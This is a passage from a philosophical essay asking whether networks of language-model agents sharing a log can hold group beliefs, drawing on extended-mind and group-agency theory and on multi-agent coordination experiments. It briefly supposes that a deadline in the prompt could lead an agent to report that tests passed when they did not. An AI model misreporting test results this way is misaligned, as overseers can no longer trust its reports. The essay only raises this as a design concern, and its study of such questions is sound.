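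In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how the crew of a US Navy ship worked out its position near land. Sailors on either side of the ship sighted landmarks and telephoned the bearings to another sailor, who logged them, and the plotter drew each one as a line on the chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position, which the sailors taking the bearings didn't know and the plotter learned only by drawing the lines. When the ship's gyrocompass failed on one voyage, the crew had to correct every bearing by hand, and they settled into an efficient way of dividing up the arithmetic that nobody had planned. Hutchins concluded that the crew with its charts and instruments formed a cognitive system whose abilities differed from those of any individual sailor. This view is known as distributed cognition.

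The mark on the chart represents the ship's position and guides how the crew steers, as a belief about the position would. But this example offers only limited support for the idea that a belief can exist in an unread record, because the plotter looks at the chart all the time. He believes the ship is where the mark is, so we don't need another believer to explain the steering.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers discussed unread records in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, hears about it too and looks up the address in his notebook. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as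 memory does for her. Their argument relies on Otto always carrying the notebook, easily finding what he needs, and trusting it automatically, so it doesn't imply that people believe everything they could look up. Otto also wrote the address there because he had accepted it, though Clark and Chalmers weren't sure this last feature was necessary.

A log can have all these features. The program could put the relevant entries into each agent's context at the start of every task, and the agents could act on them without checking them again. Entries could also reach the log only after the agents had accepted them by the system's usual procedure. But if the agents search the log only now and then, or rerun the tests regardless of what it contains, they use it more like a reference book. Agents that trust the log automatically will also act on false entries, so if the system is to fit the facts,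 it needs some way to reopen an entry when new evidence arrives, just as people need to be able to reconsider their memories.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that a notebook can affect what a mind does without being part of it. We can point to a boundary between a person's brain and their notebook, but it is harder to say which of a language model's memory is internal. A's context is itself a record that other software maintains. Someone who accepts that A can believe something because it is in that context therefore can't reject the log merely because the log is a file.

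A larger difficulty is that Otto was already a believer, and the notebook only added to what he believed. A, B and C might likewise each believe what the log contains, while the network believes nothing. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's mental states might partly consist of another person's, but this still adds to the beliefs of an individual. To ascribe the entry to the network, we also need the results of the replacement test and a reason to think the network is an agent. The entry stays in force as agents come and go, and no agent has a better claim to it than the others, as the coordinator would if it alone read the log.

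### Does the coordinator do all the believing?

This suggests that in most pipelines the coordinator believes that the change is fit, and A, B and C merely inform it. For example, if a minister reads reports from three advisers and decides that a bridge is safe, the belief is hers, and the advisers don't become parts of a larger believer by writing to her. Theorists of group agency have to accept something similar. Moen points out that a group under a dictator isn't an agent in its own right, because its attitudes are just the dictator's.

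People often believe what experts tell them without being able to give the experts' reasons. The minister, for example, can't inspect the bridge. The coordinator likewise can't run the tests or read the permissions, so most of its grounds for release are in A and B, but that doesn't show that the pipeline believes anything.

A better reply is that, on long tasks, a belief can outlast any one coordinator. If the work outgrows a coordinator's context, the program may start a new coordinator with a summary of the work so far. Several coordinators may take part in a single release, and the view that the change is fit to release outlasts each of them. Someone who thinks that only coordinators believe can answer that each one acquires the belief by reading the summary, as a new minister might from her predecessor's files. This describes the handover correctly, but it doesn't settle which counts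 if the new coordinator's view conflicts with the records.

Suppose the coordinator concludes that the change is fit to deploy, although the log contains B's refusal. If the deployment tool follows the coordinator's conclusion, the change goes live and the pipeline acts on the coordinator's belief, as the objection predicts. If the tool instead checks the log, blocks the release and sends the matter back to B, the system's position differs from the coordinator's, and the coordinator is more like an official whose decisions the organisation can overrule. Designers usually add such checks for safety, but the checks also strengthen the case that the pipeline has a view of its own.

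### Do the members explain everything?

Individualists object to group belief however the group is organised. The philosopher Robert Rupert argues that when people work together, their own mental states and the notes, charts and messages they exchange already explain what the group does, so a group belief would have nothing left to cause. Kirk Ludwig similarly argues in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* (2015) that "The crew fixed the ship's position" is true if several sailors all contributed to the result. The crew doesn't have to be a further agent.

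Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how individuals interact within groups. He thinks these interactions can explain the behaviour that List and Pettit say can't be explained at the level of individuals. In his view, group agency can still be a useful fiction, but the real agents are the individuals.

Frank Jackson and Pettit have argued that explanations at different levels can complement each other. Suppose the maintenance service considers version 11 unsafe. One instance removes it from a server on Monday, another refuses to install it on Tuesday, and a third tells a customer to update on Wednesday. An individualist can explain each event by what that instance had read. But the service's view explains all three events, and it also lets us predict what an instance that doesn't exist yet will do on Thursday.

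Rupert could reply that the log entry explains all this without being a belief. This is a fair objection to inferring a belief from a single useful record, so the defender has to show that the entry also does the other things beliefs do, such as combining with other entries and changing in response to evidence. The reply also weakens List's argument from indispensability. An engineer with complete records can trace every message in the system, so ascribing beliefs to the whole is never strictly indispensable, though it may be the only practical way to predict a large system.

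But engineers can also trace every calculation inside A. If a complete account of the mechanism rules out beliefs in the network, it should rule them out in A too. Individualists about human groups don't face this problem, because we already know that people have beliefs, whatever neuroscientists discover about the brain. With language models, an individualist first has to show that the members believe anything. If the members have no beliefs, Rupert's explanation would have to cite their computations instead, and someone who accepts useful fictions would have as much reason to treat the network as a believer as to treat A as one.

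### Members who vote strategically

Moen separately argues that treating groups as believers often fails to predict what they do. Suppose the members of a political party vote on whether greenhouse gases cause global warming and on whether, if they do, the party should support cuts in emissions. The party then infers its policy from the results. The evidence that the gases cause warming is overwhelming and every member believes that they do, but two-thirds of the members don't want the party to support cuts. This majority could vote honestly on both questions and still get the policy it wants, but it also votes against the science in case other members lie or change their minds. The party therefore denies that greenhouse gases cause global warming, and an observer who assumed that it would believe what the evidence supports would have predicted wrongly.

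List and Pettit recognise that members may vote strategically, and reply that a group needs incentives that make it rational for members to say what they think. A voting procedure can guarantee this if it decides each proposition separately and if extra support for a proposition can never turn the group against it. But a group that judges connected questions usually can't decide them separately without risking inconsistency. The other option is to make members care more about getting each premise right than about the outcome, which List and Pettit admit is hard. Moen concludes that the theory works reliably only for idealised groups.

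The objection is mainly about predicting beliefs from evidence. Once the party has denied the science, an observer can predict from that denial that it will oppose a carbon tax and criticise the next climate report. People also deny things because the truth would be inconvenient. Moen's example is a woman called Linda, who rejects climate science because she wants to keep consuming as much as she does. He replies that Linda doesn't contain smaller agents who know better and misreport their beliefs, whereas the party does. This difference gives us reason to trust the intentional stance less with parties than with people, but it doesn't show that the stance is useless with parties, particularly for predicting what they will do after they have taken a position.

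With models, a designer has more control over the incentives. She can ask B about the user's permissions without telling it what depends on the answer or how A has voted, which would be hard to arrange in a political party. She can also create the problem by accident. If she tells A that the release has to go out by Friday, she gives it a reason to report that the tests passed. So whether the network's views respond to evidence depends partly on how she words the prompts.

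Moen also discusses a case without strategic voting, taken from Dietrich and List. It works much like a pipeline in which A alone decides whether the tests passed and B alone decides whether the change is authorised. A reports that the tests passed but privately doubts that the change is authorised, while B reports that the change is authorised but privately doubts that the tests passed. Each would block the release, yet the coordinator approves it because both reports are positive. Moen thinks a group's beliefs in such cases are hard to predict without looking at its members, but someone who knows only which component does which job would predict this one correctly. The group's belief may well be true, too, since each component's doubt concerns the question it knows less about.

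### Can a group be rational enough to believe?

Flanagan thinks group agency is not wholly rational, because we can identify a group's intention only through the rule that produced it. Giving the group a spokesperson doesn't change this. A prime minister can tell her spokesman what she thinks, but nobody knows a company's mind the way she knows her own, so the company's spokeswoman has to go back to how its members voted.

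Flanagan gives an example of what this allows, the 1949 US Supreme Court case *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer*. Five justices upheld a statute, but they relied on two different arguments, each of which a majority of the Court rejected. Justice Frankfurter, who dissented, complained that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". We still say that the Court decided to uphold the statute. Flanagan therefore proposes a minimal standard for group intentions. They shouldn't form a cycle, in which a group prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, but they needn't follow from the group's beliefs.

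Flanagan's standard may be enough for intentions, but not for beliefs, which have to combine with one another and support decisions. A system that met only this standard could make decisions without having any beliefs that explained them. This reasonably describes an ensemble that votes only on release.

His argument applies less well to a system with a log. An engineer can change an entry from "fit" to "unfit" and see what the system does next, even if she doesn't know which votes produced the entry. She can therefore identify the system's attitudes by their effects, as in Herrmann and Levinstein's test of use for a single model. If the system also corrects contradictions in the log, she can find out what it believes without dropping the requirement that beliefs be consistent.

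### The first belief

Some philosophers doubt that a group could ever start to have beliefs. If a group forms its beliefs one at a time by its own procedure, and takes none from its members, at some point it must have exactly one belief. But many philosophers, called holists, think nobody can have just one belief. Believing that a change is authorised, for example, requires some idea of what a user is and what permission allows. Arto Laitinen calls this difficulty the problem of the first belief.

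A functionalist can answer that a simple belief needs only the right causes and effects, so a system could have one without having any other beliefs. This would allow the robot with the cylinders to have a belief, but it is less convincing for a belief about authorisation. Another answer is that the group's words get their meaning from the wider community. Laitinen compares a group like this to a pawn in chess, whose position in the game makes sense to people but not to the pawn itself.

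The group could also inherit its background beliefs from its members. This answer works better for models than for most committees, because the models that write and read the log can already use words like "user" and "permission". If A, B and C share the same weights, they also have far more background in common than any three people do. But if the system inherited everything its members accept, it would count as believing that Paris is the capital of France, even though its work never depended on that fact. There would then be little difference between what the members all believe and what the system believes.

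A more limited version avoids this. The members' shared understanding determines what the log entries mean, but only the system's own procedure determines which entries it accepts. A company could therefore change what its system believes by replacing the models, without editing the log. If the new models take "authorised" to include changes that the user hasn't forbidden, every old entry about authorisation will change in meaning.

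Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, explores a related puzzle in Pettit's theory. According to Pettit, people become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but it is hard to see how a group could do this unless it were already an agent. This is less of a problem for software, because an engineer can set up the log and the procedures before any model runs.

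### When the members are models

List suggests that we can view group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, with people and their procedures as the hardware. If agency depends on how a system is organised rather than what it is made of, it can exist in brains, computers and firms. A network of language models runs on electronic hardware like other AI systems, but is organised like a firm. List noted in 2021 that research on multi-agent systems typically focused more on how the agents interact than on whether the whole system becomes an agent.

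List also distinguishes AI systems from groups, whose attitudes supervene on those of their members. An AI system's attitudes don't supervene on those of its designers, who only cause the system to be as it is. He compares the designers to the parents of an adult, who helped make her who she is but don't share her actions.

A system of models involves both relations. The engineers caused it to exist, but they may never have heard of the change it is about to release, so its view of the change can't be a summary of theirs. The models are part of the system, so the individualist's objections still apply to them. The log and the software are also part of the system, and they can preserve its view of the change after every instance that helped form that view has stopped.

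Human groups also depend on their members' willingness to take part. As Moen explains, List and Pettit think a group agent arises when each member intends to form and enact it, and Pettit includes acquiescence among his five elements. A reviewer model may have no information about the other reviewers, so it can hardly intend to form an agent with them. If this condition is essential, most systems of models can't be group agents in List and Pettit's sense.

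But the condition matters in human groups because their members have lives of their own and can refuse to cooperate or leave. In software, it is mostly the program that starts the models and passes their outputs along that keeps them working together. Brain cells don't agree to be part of a person either. So a network of models could meet List's three conditions for an agent without being much like a committee, and whether its models had agreed to take part would matter less than whether they reliably use and correct the log.

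## Can experiments show that a group of models is more than a collection?

An engineer can check whether a network uses and corrects its shared log by reading the log. Some researchers instead record what every agent in a group does and test whether the group's behaviour has properties that its members' behaviour lacks.

Performance is the simplest thing to measure. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing a group's score on a task by the best score that a single agent can reach with the same computing budget. A ratio above 1 means that the agents gained from working together, not just from using more computation. A company could use this ratio to decide whether three reviewers are worth paying for, but a high ratio is only weak evidence that the reviewers form a unit. A and B might do better than one model simply because A is good at running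 tests and B is good at reading permissions. Other researchers have therefore turned to information theory to measure how the parts of a system fit together.

### Information that no part carries alone

If someone tosses two fair coins and records each as 0 or 1, the "exclusive-or" of the two numbers is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| First coin | Second coin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
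| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Someone who sees that the first coin shows 1 still has no idea whether the result is 0 or 1, so the first coin carries 0 bits about the result. The same is true of the second coin. But the two coins together determine the result, so together they carry 1 bit about it. Synergy is information that parts carry together but none carries alone.

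Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend that researchers use partial information decomposition whenever they claim that an AI system is more than the sum of its parts. This method divides the information two sources provide about a target into four amounts: information available from either source (redundancy), only from the first, only from the second, and only from the two combined (synergy). *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) explains that redundancy needs its own category because adding up the contributions of two identical sources would count the same information twice.

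Observations determine only three quantities, which are the information in each source alone and the information in both together. To get four amounts from these three, researchers need an extra rule. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the information in the less informative source. Suppose p and q in the release system are independent and each is true half the time. Each then carries about 0.31 bits about whether "p and q" is true, and together they carry about 0.81 bits. Under the common rule, redundancy is about 0.31 bits and synergy is 0.5 bits.

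Under this rule, two unrelated facts share 0.31 bits, which is odd, and Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the rule may give only an upper limit on redundancy. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, some based on incompatible requirements. The choice of rule affects both measures because the observations fix the difference between synergy and redundancy, so a rule that gives a higher value for one also gives a higher value for the other. But at least under this rule, the "and" in a ten-line script is enough to produce half a bit of synergy.

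### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. In each round, every agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50. A program adds up the ten numbers, compares the total with a hidden target, and sends every agent the same feedback, either "too high" or "too low". Each agent sees its own earlier guesses and the feedback from those rounds, but not the other agents' guesses or the size of the group.

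Agents that all reason in the same way easily get stuck. Suppose ten agents each say a number, and the numbers have to add up to 126. If every agent says 12, the total is 120, and if every agent says 13, the total is 130. To reach 126, six agents have to say 13 and four have to say 12, without communicating.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents got the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the range still possible. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

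To make the guesses comparable, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each one (12.6 in the example) and sorted the results into high and low. For each pair of agents, one test measures how much information about their next guesses is available only from both current guesses together. The group's score is the median over all pairs.

A second test, the "practical criterion", looks at the whole group. Let V be the group's current error, V′ its error in the next round, and X₁ to X₁₀ the agents' current guesses. I(a; b) is the number of bits that a carries about b. The score is

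S = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + I(X₂; V′) + … + I(X₁₀; V′)]

A positive score means that the group's error gives more information about its own future than the agents' guesses do when each is measured separately and the amounts are added. Even a pair of light switches can get a positive score. Suppose someone tosses a coin after every round to decide whether to flip both switches or neither. Whether the switches match never changes, so it predicts itself perfectly, but the position of one switch alone doesn't help predict it. If the switches were equally likely to match or differ at the start, the score is 1. Overlap between the parts lowers the score. If ten agents all copied one unchanging entry, equally likely to be "yes" or "no", each agent would carry the full bit and the score would be 1 − 10 = −9.

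A further test measures how much information the guesses of three agents at a time give about the group's next error, and whether all three guesses together give more than the best pair.

The groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Together, the 600 groups showed synergy on both the pair test and the practical criterion. On the pair test, 37 per cent of plain groups and 44 per cent of groups with personas scored significantly higher than shuffled versions of their own data. Only 18 per cent did in the third condition, where the scores were not clearly above zero after a correction for bias (p = 0.099).

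On the test of threes, the third condition was the only one in which three agents' guesses carried significantly more information about the group's next error than shuffled data would (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, compared with 0.97 and 0.85 in the other conditions). Riedl interprets this as a change from a set of individuals to a stable collective. Yet in this condition three agents' guesses carried no more information than those of the best pair among them. Riedl's explanation is that the agents can't observe one another, so each adjusts to the feedback they all receive. The groups in this condition therefore looked most like units mainly because their members overlapped, which is the opposite of synergy. Ten thermostats in one room would also be predictable from one another, because they all respond to the same temperature.

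Synergy may still have helped. In the first ten rounds, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but the two together did (p = 0.014). Riedl doesn't claim that the group does better than one agent would. A single agent that halved the range each time could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses, so the group would probably do badly on Fan and colleagues' ratio.

Riedl also tested four other models. Groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B solved at most 14 per cent of games in any condition, while groups of the other three solved between 51 and 75 per cent. One of these, Qwen3, often reasoned in circles because it treated the feedback as being about its own number, and couldn't reconcile 8 being too low with 9 being too high. Riedl got around this by telling agents to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once.

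### Few significant groups, one very significant result

On the practical criterion, about 3.5 per cent of the 600 GPT-4.1 groups had a p-value below 0.05, less than the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance if there were no effect. But when Riedl combined the p-values by Fisher's method, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶, both overall and within each condition.

These figures are compatible because Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of all the p-values, so it responds to many slightly low values as well as to a few very low ones. If 200 groups each had a p-value of 0.15, none would be significant alone, but the combined p-value would be far below 10⁻¹⁶. Riedl's groups seem to fit this pattern. Before any correction for trends, three-quarters of them scored at least 0.1 above the median of their own shuffled data, but few scored high enough to be significant individually. The share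 of significant groups is a poor guide to the combined result. It was almost the same among the Llama 3.1 8B groups, at 3.3 per cent, but their combined p-value was 1.

The practical criterion therefore gives evidence of a small shift across many groups, but doesn't let us identify any particular group as a collective. A test that pools 600 groups will also detect small differences between real and shuffled data that coordination didn't cause. For example, if all the agents narrow their guesses over time, they create a trend that shuffling destroys. When Riedl removed steady trends, the median excess over shuffled data fell from 0.19 to 0.07. When Riedl instead accounted for how agents following a mechanical search would behave, it was 0.11. Both were still significantly above zero.

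The pair test was less stable. Riedl repeated it with guesses sorted into three levels instead of two. When Riedl removed steady trends, the plain and persona conditions passed and the third failed (p = 0.99). With the allowance for mechanical search, only the third passed (p = 0.025). Riedl gives more weight to the second comparison because it is stricter, but a reader who preferred the first would draw the opposite conclusion about all three conditions. Riedl also calls the common rule for redundancy conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy, but for two sources, any such overestimate inflates synergy by the same amount.

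### People playing the same game

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, April 2026) compared groups of models with groups of people who had played this game for a study published in 2011. The groups had between 2 and 17 players. Each played ten games of up to 15 rounds, and in half of the games the feedback also showed how far off the total was. The table gives the average number of rounds to a solution, counting unsolved games as 15, for people and for two models instructed to reason step by step.

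| Players | Feedback | People | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | direction only | 9.3 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| 2–3 | exact error | 4.3 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| 4–7 | direction only | 10.8 | 7.6 | 10.0 |
| 4–7 | exact error | 8.7 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| 10–17 | direction only | 12.9 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| 10–17 | exact error | 11.1 | 12.9 | 14.8 |

Small and medium groups of models did better than people when told only "too high" or "too low". Being told the exact error helped people a lot, but it helped DeepSeek-V3 little except in small groups, and Llama 3.3 did worse. One reason is that the models overcorrected. If three agents are each told that the total is 9 too high and each subtracts 9, the total falls by 27. On average, groups of people corrected by 0.77 points for each point of error, while groups of models corrected by 1.39.

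In the largest groups, 19 per cent of people also kept the same number throughout a game with exact feedback, which left fewer players who had to coordinate. No model did this in any game. People needed fewer rounds as they played more games, but most models didn't improve. Mixing models in one group made the guesses more varied but didn't improve the results. Maini and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, to keep its guess more often. Groups of this model tended to do best when they kept their guesses some of the time, and worse when they almost always changed or almost always kept them.

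Riedl found lasting differences between agents, and Maini and colleagues found agents that rarely stopped changing their guesses. Both can be true, since one agent may guess higher than another on average even if both change their numbers every round. The studies also used different prompts and mostly different models.

Even if models played just as people do, Rupert's objection to group belief would still apply. A player who thinks "the others are adjusting, so I'll stay at 12" has a belief about the others. Such beliefs, together with the feedback, may be enough to explain how the group hits the target.

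### Conventions that nobody chose

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studied larger populations. The researchers repeatedly paired two agents at random from a group of 24 that all ran on the same model. Each picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt contained its last five encounters and described a game with one other player, with no mention of a population.

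Populations of all four models tested settled on a single letter, three of them within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations that chose from 26 letters. Once a population had settled, the researchers added agents that always used a different letter. With Llama 3 70B, one such agent in 48, or 2 per cent, was enough to overturn the weaker of two conventions. The most resistant case, with Llama 2, required 67 per cent.

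The populations also had preferences that the agents at first seemed to lack. Choosing between the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history picked M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third encounter, agents picked M 56.3 per cent of the time, and populations settled on M more often than on Q. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias and say that it is hard to deduce from agents in isolation.

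Their own data show that it comes from a bias in each agent, which appears only once the agent has a history. An agent that plays M and meets Q, then plays Q and meets M, chooses M next 84.8 per cent of the time. If we swap the letters throughout that history, an unbiased agent should choose Q just as often, but the actual figure is 45.1 per cent. An investigator could find this bias without running a population, by giving one agent a made-up record of past encounters.

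Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) did something very similar in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every possible state of its memory, then simulated populations by drawing from these probabilities. The simulations closely matched populations of real models. Population size strongly affected the outcome. When GPT-4o populations chose between "White" and "African", the share of populations that settled on "African" rose from 63 per cent at the smallest size shown to 100 per cent at the largest. With "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent preferred "straight", but populations of six or more leaned towards "gay". For very large populations, equations based on the same probabilities predicted the outcome.

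These results give designers a good reason to test whole populations, since testing one fresh agent would miss the bias. But the outcome follows from how individual agents respond to their histories and from the rule that pairs them. Similarly, the premise-based coordinator's verdict follows from the reviewers' votes on p and q.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, question whether the conventions emerged from interaction. They argue that the models may be repeating what they learned about such games in training. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and identified repeating a successful move as the best strategy. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models identified it as a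 game with only two players. If every agent stuck with the first letter that worked, different pairs would stick with different letters and the population would never agree. Some Llama 3.1 populations also abandoned a letter they had all agreed on, although nobody had introduced a committed group.

The reply makes it unlikely that the agents were following a memorised script for the whole population, although their habits in each encounter may well come from training. The source of these habits matters less for group belief than what the population ends up with. All the agents use M, but none has any information that a group exists, so "we use M" isn't a common attitude in List's sense. The convention also can't be right or wrong about anything, since M was no better than Q until agents began to use it.

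### From joint structure to belief

Riedl warns against taking synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition or consciousness, and notes that similar structure arises among simple learning agents and in contagion. Synergy also exists inside single models. Riedl and Rosas describe a study of attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. Pairs of heads in the middle layers showed the most synergy, and disabling synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. If synergy were enough for belief, the middle layers of A, groups of agents and the two light switches would all have beliefs. So we can't use synergy to determine which of these, if any, has beliefs.

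Although a high synergy score is weak evidence for group belief, a low score is no evidence against it, because synergy may be low even where the case for a group's belief is strongest. Riedl and Rosas point out that losing a single part can destroy synergistic information, while redundant information survives. The network's view that a change is fit for release survives the replacement of any one agent because every agent reads the same log. On the practical criterion, a network like this would score far below zero, much like the ten agents that copy one entry.

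To link a joint state to belief, an experimenter would first have to show that the state has content. The group's error in Riedl's game carries information about the next error, but that isn't enough, because smoke carries information about fire and has no beliefs. A belief can also be false, so the experimenter could falsely report "too low" after a total that was too high, and see whether the group then behaves in several different ways as if the target were higher than that total. If the agents only raise their next guesses, ten agents responding separately to the feedback would explain the result.

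The system would also have to use the state. Riedl's measures track which patterns come before which, and Riedl claims nothing about causes beyond that order. In the guessing game, only the program that gives the feedback calculates the total, and that program is part of the game rather than the group. The light switches suggest a more direct test. If a system acts on whether two components match, changing one should alter its behaviour, but changing both should not. If changing both does alter its behaviour, the system is responding to the components separately.

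Last, the state must change in response to evidence. Committed agents can overturn a convention, but they do it by making the old letter unrewarding to use, without giving any reason to think it was mistaken. To test for a response to evidence, an experimenter could change the hidden target halfway through a game, or tell some agents that earlier feedback was wrong, and check whether the group corrects what depended on the old information and leaves the rest alone.

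One experiment could run all of these tests on the release network. An engineer divides the evidence about the login fault between A and B as before. She checks whether the network recommends the change to users who can't log in, whether it stops when she alters A's test results, and whether it withdraws the recommendation after a user reports that the fault is still there. She then replaces A and B and asks the network again. Many networks would fail at the first step, as the groups in HiddenBench did when their members didn't share their private facts. A network that passed every step would have a state with the content, use and responsiveness of a belief, whatever its synergy score.

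## Is "belief" the right category, or is another one needed?

A network that passed all these tests would do much of what a believer does, but calling its state a belief could still mislead people into expecting every agent to give the same answer, or the network to keep its view when its owner's goals change. Philosophers have proposed several other categories for such states, some for human groups and some for AI.

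People have to learn a new category, and they may disagree about where it applies. Adding one is justified if it captures a regularity that the old categories miss, or prevents a false prediction that they lead to. "Subdoxastic" meets this standard because it keeps people from thinking that a speaker believes the grammatical rules in her language system, and so wrongly expecting her to draw conclusions from them. "Common knowledge" also meets it, because it explains why the two generals never attack. A word for beliefs that a system forms on Tuesdays would not, because it would pick out real states without helping anyone predict anything.

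Chalmers defends propositional attitudes in general in a similar way. In principle, he says, an engineer could predict everything an AI system does from its algorithm alone. But people would struggle to follow an explanation based on the algorithm, it wouldn't show why the system acted as it did, and it might miss generalisations that hold across many mechanisms. Chalmers grants that the algorithm will often predict better, and he doesn't claim that attitudes always give the best explanation.

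### Accepting without believing

One alternative to belief is acceptance. Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, begin with the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between the two. To believe p is to be disposed to feel that p is true when one thinks about the matter. To accept p is to have a policy of using p as a premise in some context, whether or not it feels true. A lawyer who believes that her client is guilty can decline to accept it while she prepares her closing argument, and a scientist can accept a hypothesis long enough to design an experiment. Cohen thought that organisations accept premises and pursue goals but don't believe or desire anything, partly because nothing can stimulate feelings in an organisation.

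Unless A has feelings, this argument counts against A as much as against the release system. It also depends on a disputed account of belief. Leslie Stevenson points out that a widow may feel her husband is in the house while knowing he is dead, and we wouldn't say she believes he is there. Most philosophers who now use the distinction give feelings a smaller role or none. Gilbert and Pilchman list six contrasts typical of the recent debate, and the last column of the table applies them to the verdict that a pipeline's coordinator records.

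| | Belief | Acceptance | The pipeline's recorded verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | involuntary | voluntary | follows from the reports, unless the coordinator can overrule them |
| Aim | truth | usefulness | depends on what the prompts ask for |
| What shapes it | evidence | practical goals | test results and permissions, and perhaps a deadline |
| Fit with other attitudes | should fit with them | need not | depends on whether the software checks for conflicts |
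| Context | the same in every context | can vary | applies to every task that reads the log |
| Degrees | yes | no | usually no |

K. Brad Wray, Anthonie Meijers and Raul Hakli use contrasts like these to argue that groups accept things but don't believe them. They mainly criticize Margaret Gilbert's account of group belief. According to Gilbert, people collectively believe p when they are jointly committed to believing p "as a body", which means speaking and behaving, when they act as group members, as a single believer of p would. Suppose Joe says "Lovely day!" to be pleasant, and Karen agrees for the same reason. When Fred complains about the weather, Karen can correctly tell him "We think it's a lovely day", whatever she and Joe privately think. Neither can cancel the commitment alone, and each can rebuke the other for contradicting it.

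Wray would say that Joe and Karen have only accepted that it is a lovely day. They adopted the view voluntarily, because it suited their goals, and neither had to believe it. People can't form ordinary beliefs this way. Someone offered a fortune to believe that the sky is green still couldn't believe it. *Group Belief* uses the same distinction between acceptance and belief to defend a minimal version of Quinton's view. It argues that in the supposed cases of groups believing what no member believes, the group merely accepts the proposition.

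Distinguishing belief from a view adopted for convenience prevents a false prediction. A committee that adopted a view because it was convenient may drop it once it becomes inconvenient, even though the evidence is the same. Anyone who thought the committee believed the view would expect it to keep the view until there was new evidence.

### Who chooses a group's view?

Gilbert calls Wray, Meijers and Hakli "rejectionists", and argues that a group doesn't choose its view in the way they suppose. Nobody can accept a proposition on someone else's behalf without authority, so if a group's view is an acceptance, the group itself must have chosen it. Gilbert and Pilchman describe six strangers in a train compartment. One says that it's far too stuffy, and the others murmur their agreement. On Gilbert's theory, this agreement makes them a group, so no group existed beforehand to choose the view.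 A rejectionist could reply that a club can adopt its rules at its founding meeting, and we would still say that the club adopted them.

Gilbert (2002), in *Belief and acceptance as features of groups*, argues that a group can't produce a belief just by deciding to have it. In one example, Fran and Trudy agree that they need to believe their future is bright. This gives them a shared goal, but they don't collectively believe anything about their future until Trudy says "Our future is indeed bright!" and Fran agrees. Hakli replies that nothing stops them from taking this further step whenever they like. Gilbert and Pilchman answer that something could interrupt them, or one of them could have second thoughts. Hakli's argument seems stronger, because raising an arm is voluntary even though something could interrupt a man who has decided to do it.

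Deborah Tollefsen's answer is more promising. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that the inability to believe at will is a fact about people, perhaps due to our limits as knowers, and isn't part of what "belief" means. If she is right, a group might choose its beliefs and still really hold them.

The designer of a pipeline chose the procedure but not this verdict. If the coordinator is a script, it doesn't choose the verdict either, because it must record "fit" whenever A reports a pass and B reports that the user authorised the change. The verdict is then about as involuntary as a belief someone forms by looking.

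A coordinator that is a language model has more room to choose its verdict. An engineer can test whether it uses that room by keeping the reports the same and varying only the stakes. In one run she tells the coordinator that an important customer is waiting, and in another that nothing depends on the release. If the recorded verdict changes, the system is accepting whatever suits its goals. She should check the verdict as well as the decision to release, because someone can sensibly take a bigger risk for a bigger reward without changing their mind about the facts.

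A system may need both categories. Suppose the user writes, "Assume the tests will pass and draft the release note." C should use p as a premise for the note, but the coordinator shouldn't treat p as a reason to deploy. If the log has only one field for p, the system may release a change that nobody has tested. A designer can prevent this by recording separately what the system has established and what it is assuming for a particular task.

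But this use of acceptance doesn't depend on having several components. Models that played Darwin defended the aether while their internal representations of it hardly changed, which looks a lot like a single model accepting a claim without believing it.

Philosophers developed their definitions of belief and acceptance by thinking about individuals, and Gilbert and Pilchman suspect that it is a mistake to assume these definitions also fit groups. They suggest calling an individual's belief "belief-i" and a group's "belief-c", and studying each separately before asking whether they share features such as aiming at truth.

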